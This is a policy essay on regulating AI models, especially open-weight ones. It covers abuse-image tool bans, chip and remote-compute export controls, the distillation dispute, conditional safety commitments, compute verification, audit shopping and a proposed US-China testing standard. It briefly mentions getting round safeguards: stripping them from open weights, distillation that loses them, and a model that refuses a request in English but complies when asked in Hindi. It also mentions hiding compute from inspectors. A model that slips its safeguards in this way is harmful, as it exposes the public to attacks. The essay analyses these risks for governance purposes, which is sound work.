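The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers an add-on file trained on pictures of an abuse victim, but not a general image model. Police who find such a file on a suspect's computer don't have to prove the suspect used it. Because making these images is illegal even as a test, the government also proposed letting authorised developers and charities check whether models can produce them.

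In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited uses.

The AI Act and the British offence apply to different people. The Act regulates companies and other professional users, so someone who makes abusive images at home for personal reasons has to be prosecuted under national criminal law. The Act also distinguishes a system, such as an app with a user interface, from the model inside it. Its ban clearly covers a "nudify" app but may not cover a file of weights on a hosting site, which the British offence does cover.

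Bans like these could also strengthen the rules for hosting sites. Once possessing or supplying a particular tool is a crime, a site that receives a report about it has much less room to argue that the tool is legal.

Hacking laws mostly punish the attack. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already a crime. Lawmakers could ban possession of any model without safeguards, but this would criminalise many researchers and hobbyists, and the police would struggle to find people who run such models offline.

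### Disclosure and government purchasing

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering making American companies say on their websites whether they use Chinese models. The Straits Times reported that officials wanted to discourage companies from using them without imposing a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule.

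Disclosure would help customers and investigators trace a flaw, but only if it covered products several steps removed from the original model. Cursor's Composer 2 has an American name and developer, so a buyer might not realise there was anything to disclose. A label based on nationality would also be a poor guide to safety. A bank would have to declare a carefully tested version of Qwen but not an American model with its safeguards removed.

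Governments can also refuse to buy or use particular products. In 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred DeepSeek from government devices. Such bans work better against a recognisable app than against model weights inside another company's software. Reuters found an Alibaba model on a US government website, which suggests that agencies don't always know, or check, which models their own products use.

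### Chips and rented computing power

Export controls act before a model is released, by limiting the chips developers can use to train it. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

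Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed provided them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

The rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an Nvidia H100 chip at 15,832 units, so the limit is about 758 of these chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832).

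Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 758 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations. A limit of 758 H100s therefore allows modest projects but is too low for a company trying to keep up with the frontier. Moonshot can reportedly use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, which would be about 26 times the limit if they were all H100s in foreign data centres.

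Sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't say, the rule presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Many chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres in those countries therefore face more paperwork, including ones with few Chinese customers.

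The rule has two main weaknesses:

- **It doesn't cover data centres in the United States.** A chip installed there hasn't been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent it.
- **Its legal basis is uncertain.** The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it supported a bill to give itself authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its existing powers are enough, and a data centre might challenge that in court.

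Chip controls can weaken or delay future Chinese models, but they don't affect the models people already have. They also give Chinese developers no reason to be more careful, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly faces the same limits as one that doesn't. Over time, the controls encourage Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which American officials can't control as easily.

### The dispute over distillation

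In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that models built from such exchanges are unlikely to keep its safeguards. It also argued that the findings support chip controls, because collecting and using so much data takes advanced chips.

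Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, replied that DeepSeek's share was too small to have made much difference. Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because in 2025 it had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement weakens Anthropic's position as a defender of other people's rights over their data, but it does not affect whether Anthropic's own accusation is true.

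Distillation probably helped some Chinese developers, though it can't account for most of their progress. The amount of data alone doesn't show how much it helped. If the average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.02 percent of what it used to train Kimi K2. But developers use far less data in the later stages of training, when they teach a model to write software or carry out long tasks, and a few billion good tokens could help a lot there.

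In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". In July he accused Moonshot of such copying and of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the United States could impose sanctions, but by November it hadn't punished any Chinese AI company.

American developers have limited legal protection against distillation. It usually breaks their terms of service, but suing a company in China for breach of contract is slow, and it's doubtful that anyone owns the copyright in text a model generates. Developers can check customers' identities and block suspicious accounts, although such checks also burden honest customers.

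AI companies would like to share information about suspicious accounts with each other, but worry that this would break competition law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting companies that cooperate against distillation if they regularly publish open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. This would give customers an American alternative to Chinese open models, but it would also mean more models that can't be recalled once released.

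### When controls push users elsewhere

Strict controls on closed models can make open ones more attractive. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that such private orders can add up to a policy that nobody had a chance to comment on.

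The episode showed how much more power a government has over a closed model than over one that users can download. It also gave foreign companies a reason to avoid depending on closed models. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could turn off their models overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A company that has downloaded Qwen doesn't face that risk. It isn't clear how many customers switched because of the June order, since Chinese models were already gaining users through lower prices.

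The United States has never had an equivalent control on published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the largest models' weights, but Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes the rule as covering only closed models. The Trump administration announced within months that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

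China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights. In July its commerce ministry was reportedly in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads a later Chinese proposal for export controls as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of weights, though it isn't doing so now. Such limits might keep a dangerous model off the internet, but Beijing could also use them to protect its companies' technology or to pressure countries that rely on that technology.

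### Bills before Congress

As of 1 December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the main bills on these subjects. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were negotiating over which chip controls to add to the annual defence bill, and that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported including some. Under the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, China would be permanently barred from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Negotiators were also considering parts of the Chip Security Act, which aims to make smuggled chips easier to detect.

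The FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI, is less advanced. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits when AI systems help to build new models. The new version would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. Bessent has instead proposed an independent regulator that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews.

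Bills that haven't become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Chip controls have the better chance of passing before then, because both parties' leaders support them and they could pass as part of a defence bill. These controls would not restrict the model weights that American companies publish.

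## What could make a shared standard hold when some rivals stay out?

No government can make every developer follow its safety rules, so a shared standard has to work even if some rivals never join. Companies or governments could agree to follow the standard only once enough rivals have signed, check what developers are doing, accept each other's tests, close a large market to anyone who doesn't comply, or warn each other about dangers. Each can make joining more attractive or cheating harder to hide, but none can stop a determined outsider from publishing a dangerous open-weight model.

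### Promises that start together

Company safety frameworks rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the company takes a set precaution if a model reaches a dangerous capability. A conditional commitment, by contrast, binds a company only if named rivals make or keep the same promise.

Suppose four companies are considering a month of extra tests before each release. The delay lowers each participant's payoff by 2 points. If at least three take part, a serious accident becomes less likely, which raises each of the four companies' payoffs by 3 points, even if one stays out. If fewer than three take part, nobody benefits.

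A company that starts alone loses 2. Hoping that others will join doesn't help much, because the company's decision matters only if exactly two of the others take part. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to take part, the chance of exactly two doing so is at most 44 percent. Taking part therefore adds at most 1.33 to the company's expected benefit, which is less than the 2 it gives up.

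A contract that takes effect on the third signature removes this risk. Signing costs nothing until two others have signed, and each of the three then gets 3 − 2 = 1. The table shows what a company gets from this contract, and from one that needs all four signatures:

| Other companies that sign | Three signatures needed: sign / stay out | Four signatures needed: sign / stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
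| 2 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 0 |

If a contract among four companies needs only three signatures, a company that expects the other three to sign does best by staying out and still enjoying the benefit. All four might wait for the others to go first. Requiring all four signatures removes that temptation but lets any company block the contract. If one rival is certain to refuse, only the three-signature contract can take effect.

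The example also assumes that three companies are enough, which isn't true when a single breach can put a dangerous capability online.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that conditional commitments, unlike unconditional ones, can solve a prisoner's dilemma. Its examples include a pact among American states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined. Maryland signed first, in 2007, and the pact still hasn't reached its threshold. A conditional promise protects those who sign early, but it can let them take credit for a commitment that never binds them.

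Somebody has to punish companies that break a contract. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and only those who break a pledge face penalties. In the model, penalizing only these developers worked better than punishing everyone who took risks, since some risks were worth taking. However, a company can avoid the penalty by not making a pledge.

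Hardware might make some promises harder to break. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that enforce a set of rules on AI chips for a fixed period, during which even the chips' owner can't cancel the rules. Two rivals could each lock their chips on condition that the other did the same, and renew well before the period ended. If one failed to renew, the other would have some warning before the rules expired.

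American competition law may prevent AI developers from contracting to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. Felstead (2026) applies this rule in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger was under control.

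A company that pauses on its own faces little risk under Section 1, because it has made no agreement. But Felstead notes that the firm promises, checks and penalties that would make a joint pause work are also evidence of a deal between competitors. Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued the companies that make them, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal to slow down when they endorsed Amodei's September essay. A signed contract would be much stronger evidence of a deal than public support for an essay, so companies have good reason to fear signing one.

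### What outsiders can check

A company is more likely to keep its promise if it can see that its rivals are keeping theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks, accounting for how developers use the data centres that inspectors know about and making sure there are no hidden ones.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 30 days they could run for 7.2 million chip-hours, but the developer's records account for only 6 million. If the chips are Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, the remaining 1.2 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.7 × 10^24 calculations. That is more than half the estimate given earlier for training Kimi K2, so inspectors can't ignore a gap of one-sixth.

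Power meters could help inspectors work out the total amount of computing, and secure chips could rerun samples of the declared work to check the records. Features built into the AI chips could log the chips' activity in more detail, but both sides would then have to trust whoever designed the chips.

Inspectors could save effort by ignoring data centres too small for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this may stop working as developers get better at training one model across many small sites. Many chips also run useful services, so inspectors can't simply have them switched off and need a way to tell whether chips are being used to train a model or to run one.

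Safety tests use far less computing power than training does, so a power meter won't show whether a developer tested for biological risks. Checking that requires access to the records and the model, as METR had at Anthropic. Even then, the developer of a closed model can change it or its filters the day after the test.

Published weights are easier to inspect. In The Wire China in June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out that researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and check whether it meets a standard, without trusting the developer. Testers could also publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. If a developer changed even one weight after the test, the new file's code would not match the published one.

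A model's fingerprint identifies only the original file, so inspectors won't know if someone strips the safeguards from a private copy. A standard for open-weight models therefore has to cover what a model can do after hostile changes. The weights also don't show whether the developer tested the model before release.

Better detection reduces the penalty needed to make cheating unprofitable. If skipping the tests saves a developer $10 million and others catch it 80 percent of the time, a penalty above $12.5 million is enough. If they catch it only 20 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed $50 million.

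### Accepting each other's tests

A developer that sells in five countries may have to pass five similar tests. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts results from testers the others have approved, so a developer that joins pays for one test instead of five. This requires governments to see how each tester reached its result and to agree on what counts as dangerous, which is easier for cyberattacks than for political bias.

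American states could try this first. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors. Illinois could, for example, accept an audit by anyone on California's register. Legislators from several states already work together. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the summer's incidents a warning shot.

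A register identifies auditors but doesn't prove that they are any good. Suppose five auditors each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the developer can keep trying until one of them passes it, and their errors are independent, the developer's chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. Governments could prevent this by making developers register every audit before it starts and publish the results, including failures. Auditors may also go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them, so having a public body assign them would help.

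Rivals can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, but only with models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of competition law may have kept them from including unreleased models.

Governments may lack the capacity to check one another's work. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the US's CAISI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AISI. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. With so little money, CAISI might have to accept other testers' results without examining them closely.

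### When a large market sets the rule

A large market can influence companies that never agreed to its rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies adopt EU rules worldwide because that is simpler than making a separate product for Europe.

Suppose meeting a European testing rule costs a developer $20 million, and its European sales bring in $100 million in profit before that expense. Selling the compliant version elsewhere would lose it $10 million, while maintaining a second version for other markets would cost $30 million. The developer would earn the most by selling the compliant version everywhere. If a second version cost only $5 million, it would sell the compliant version only in Europe. If European profits were only $15 million, it would leave Europe.

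Companies do sometimes withhold products. In 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images, but not the text-only versions. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. The exclusion didn't make the models safer for users elsewhere.

Open-weight developers usually publish one set of weights for everyone, so a developer that meets a European rule will probably meet it worldwide. But a free download earns little, so losing European users may not cost the developer much. Pressure works better on the cloud companies and other businesses that make money from the model, though regulators then have to find out which products contain the model.

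The US government has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Unlike a rule that any company can meet, this ban gives DeepSeek no reason to test its models more carefully, unless the company can get the ban lifted by passing a test.

### Sharing warnings

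Aviation shows how competitors can learn from each other's mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. In the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers and regulators also began studying accident data together. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, though better equipment and training account for part of the fall.

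AI companies have less reason than airlines to report safety problems. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a company may be the only one to know that its model misbehaved in a test. Telling rivals would reveal a weakness, and rivals that report nothing themselves could still learn from it. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

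*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes voluntary commitments by 15 AI companies, which included sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

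The forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that, because of competition law, its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that neither start-ups nor Elon Musk's SpaceXAI belong to the forum. Warnings shared only within the forum won't reach those companies.

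The legal risk depends on what companies share. Describing a new jailbreak is much safer than disclosing the next model's release date. In 2014 American competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

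In December 2024, the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less guidance. They have since asked for comments on possible new guidelines, according to the Department of Justice's *Agencies Launch Joint Public Inquiry for Consideration of Guidance*.

A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would go further by protecting companies that share information or jointly delay a release to address listed dangers. These include biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but not bias. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address those dangers, and notify the Department of Justice before any joint delay. The Just Security article, whose authors drafted an earlier legislative proposal on the subject, supports the bill.

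Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

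Guidance would probably be enough for technical warnings, which existing law seems to allow. It would help less with a joint delay, because federal guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing, as the subscribers did in September. Companies that want to agree on a pause would need a new law or a government order to pause.

### A narrow standard for the United States and China

Loke and Casper think open-weight models are a promising place for the two countries to start. Both governments support these models, which could lose public support in both countries after a serious incident. Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts rather than a treaty. Leading developers would advise the group, which could eventually draw up shared standards for high-risk open-weight models.

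They don't say what the standards should require. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before release. The two ideas could be combined as follows:

1. Before publishing a model above an agreed level of capability, a developer gives it to an approved tester in its own country.
2. The tester looks for cyber and biological dangers, both in the original model and after removing its safeguards and training it for harm.
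3. The tester publishes the overall result and the file's fingerprint but keeps sensitive details private.
4. After release, testers in the other country repeat the tests on the same file.

The standard would leave out political content, because the two countries' rules on it conflict. It could take effect once the main developers in both countries had signed. If the strongest developer outside the standard was four months behind, a signatory that withheld a dangerous model would keep that capability off the internet for about four months. That would give companies some time to fix their software but wouldn't be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

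Chinese developers would have more reason to join if passing the tests helped them sell to American customers. American officials, in turn, would learn more about models that American businesses already use. According to Loke and Casper, 41 percent of the models people download from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies.

Enforcement would be weak because the second country would run its tests after release. The tests could expose a false pass but couldn't force a recall. They would deter a developer from cheating only if the developer expected its own government or customers to punish it.

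The United States might find it harder to bind its developers than China would, because no American agency has a general power to stop a release. But several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, and Lee and Hedlin note that China has no central testing body like CAISI. The working group would therefore need to settle who speaks for China on technical questions.

Loke and Casper also warn that either government might use safety standards to hurt the other's companies. Publishing the test methods where possible would make this harder, since outsiders could rerun a disputed test. But detailed test questions about weapons can't safely be published, and each government may worry that its questions would reveal what its own military can do.

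Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, which is a much smaller step. The US and Chinese governments could agree on a shared method without promising to block any model that fails.

### Who might lose out

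A shared standard could protect the companies that are already ahead. A $2 million audit would take 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. In Axios, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety rules for open-weight models could entrench the largest companies.

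Private safety groups can have the same effect. About 40 large companies belong to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos model. ProMarket argues that members can secure their systems before competitors outside the group can.

Governments could pay for the tests and let any qualified developer join. They could also exempt weaker models, using a cheap first test to decide which models need a full audit. Exempting developers based on revenue would be riskier, because a small company can publish a dangerous model.

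A shared standard could also hurt poorer countries. If American and Chinese testers delay an open-weight model, a hospital in Kenya that can't afford a closed model has to wait, and Kenya's government has no say in the decision. Countries without a frontier developer may therefore see the standard as a way for the United States and China to control their access to AI.

The tests would also be worse without these countries. Ashton-Hart, a policy director at the consultancy APCO, argues that reducing bias requires testers from every culture and language. Kimi K2 Thinking's different results in Chinese and English show that a model's behaviour in one language is a poor guide to how it behaves in another. A model might refuse to help with an attack when asked in English or Chinese but agree when asked in Hindi or Swahili. Indian and Kenyan testers could check this even though neither country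 has a leading frontier developer.
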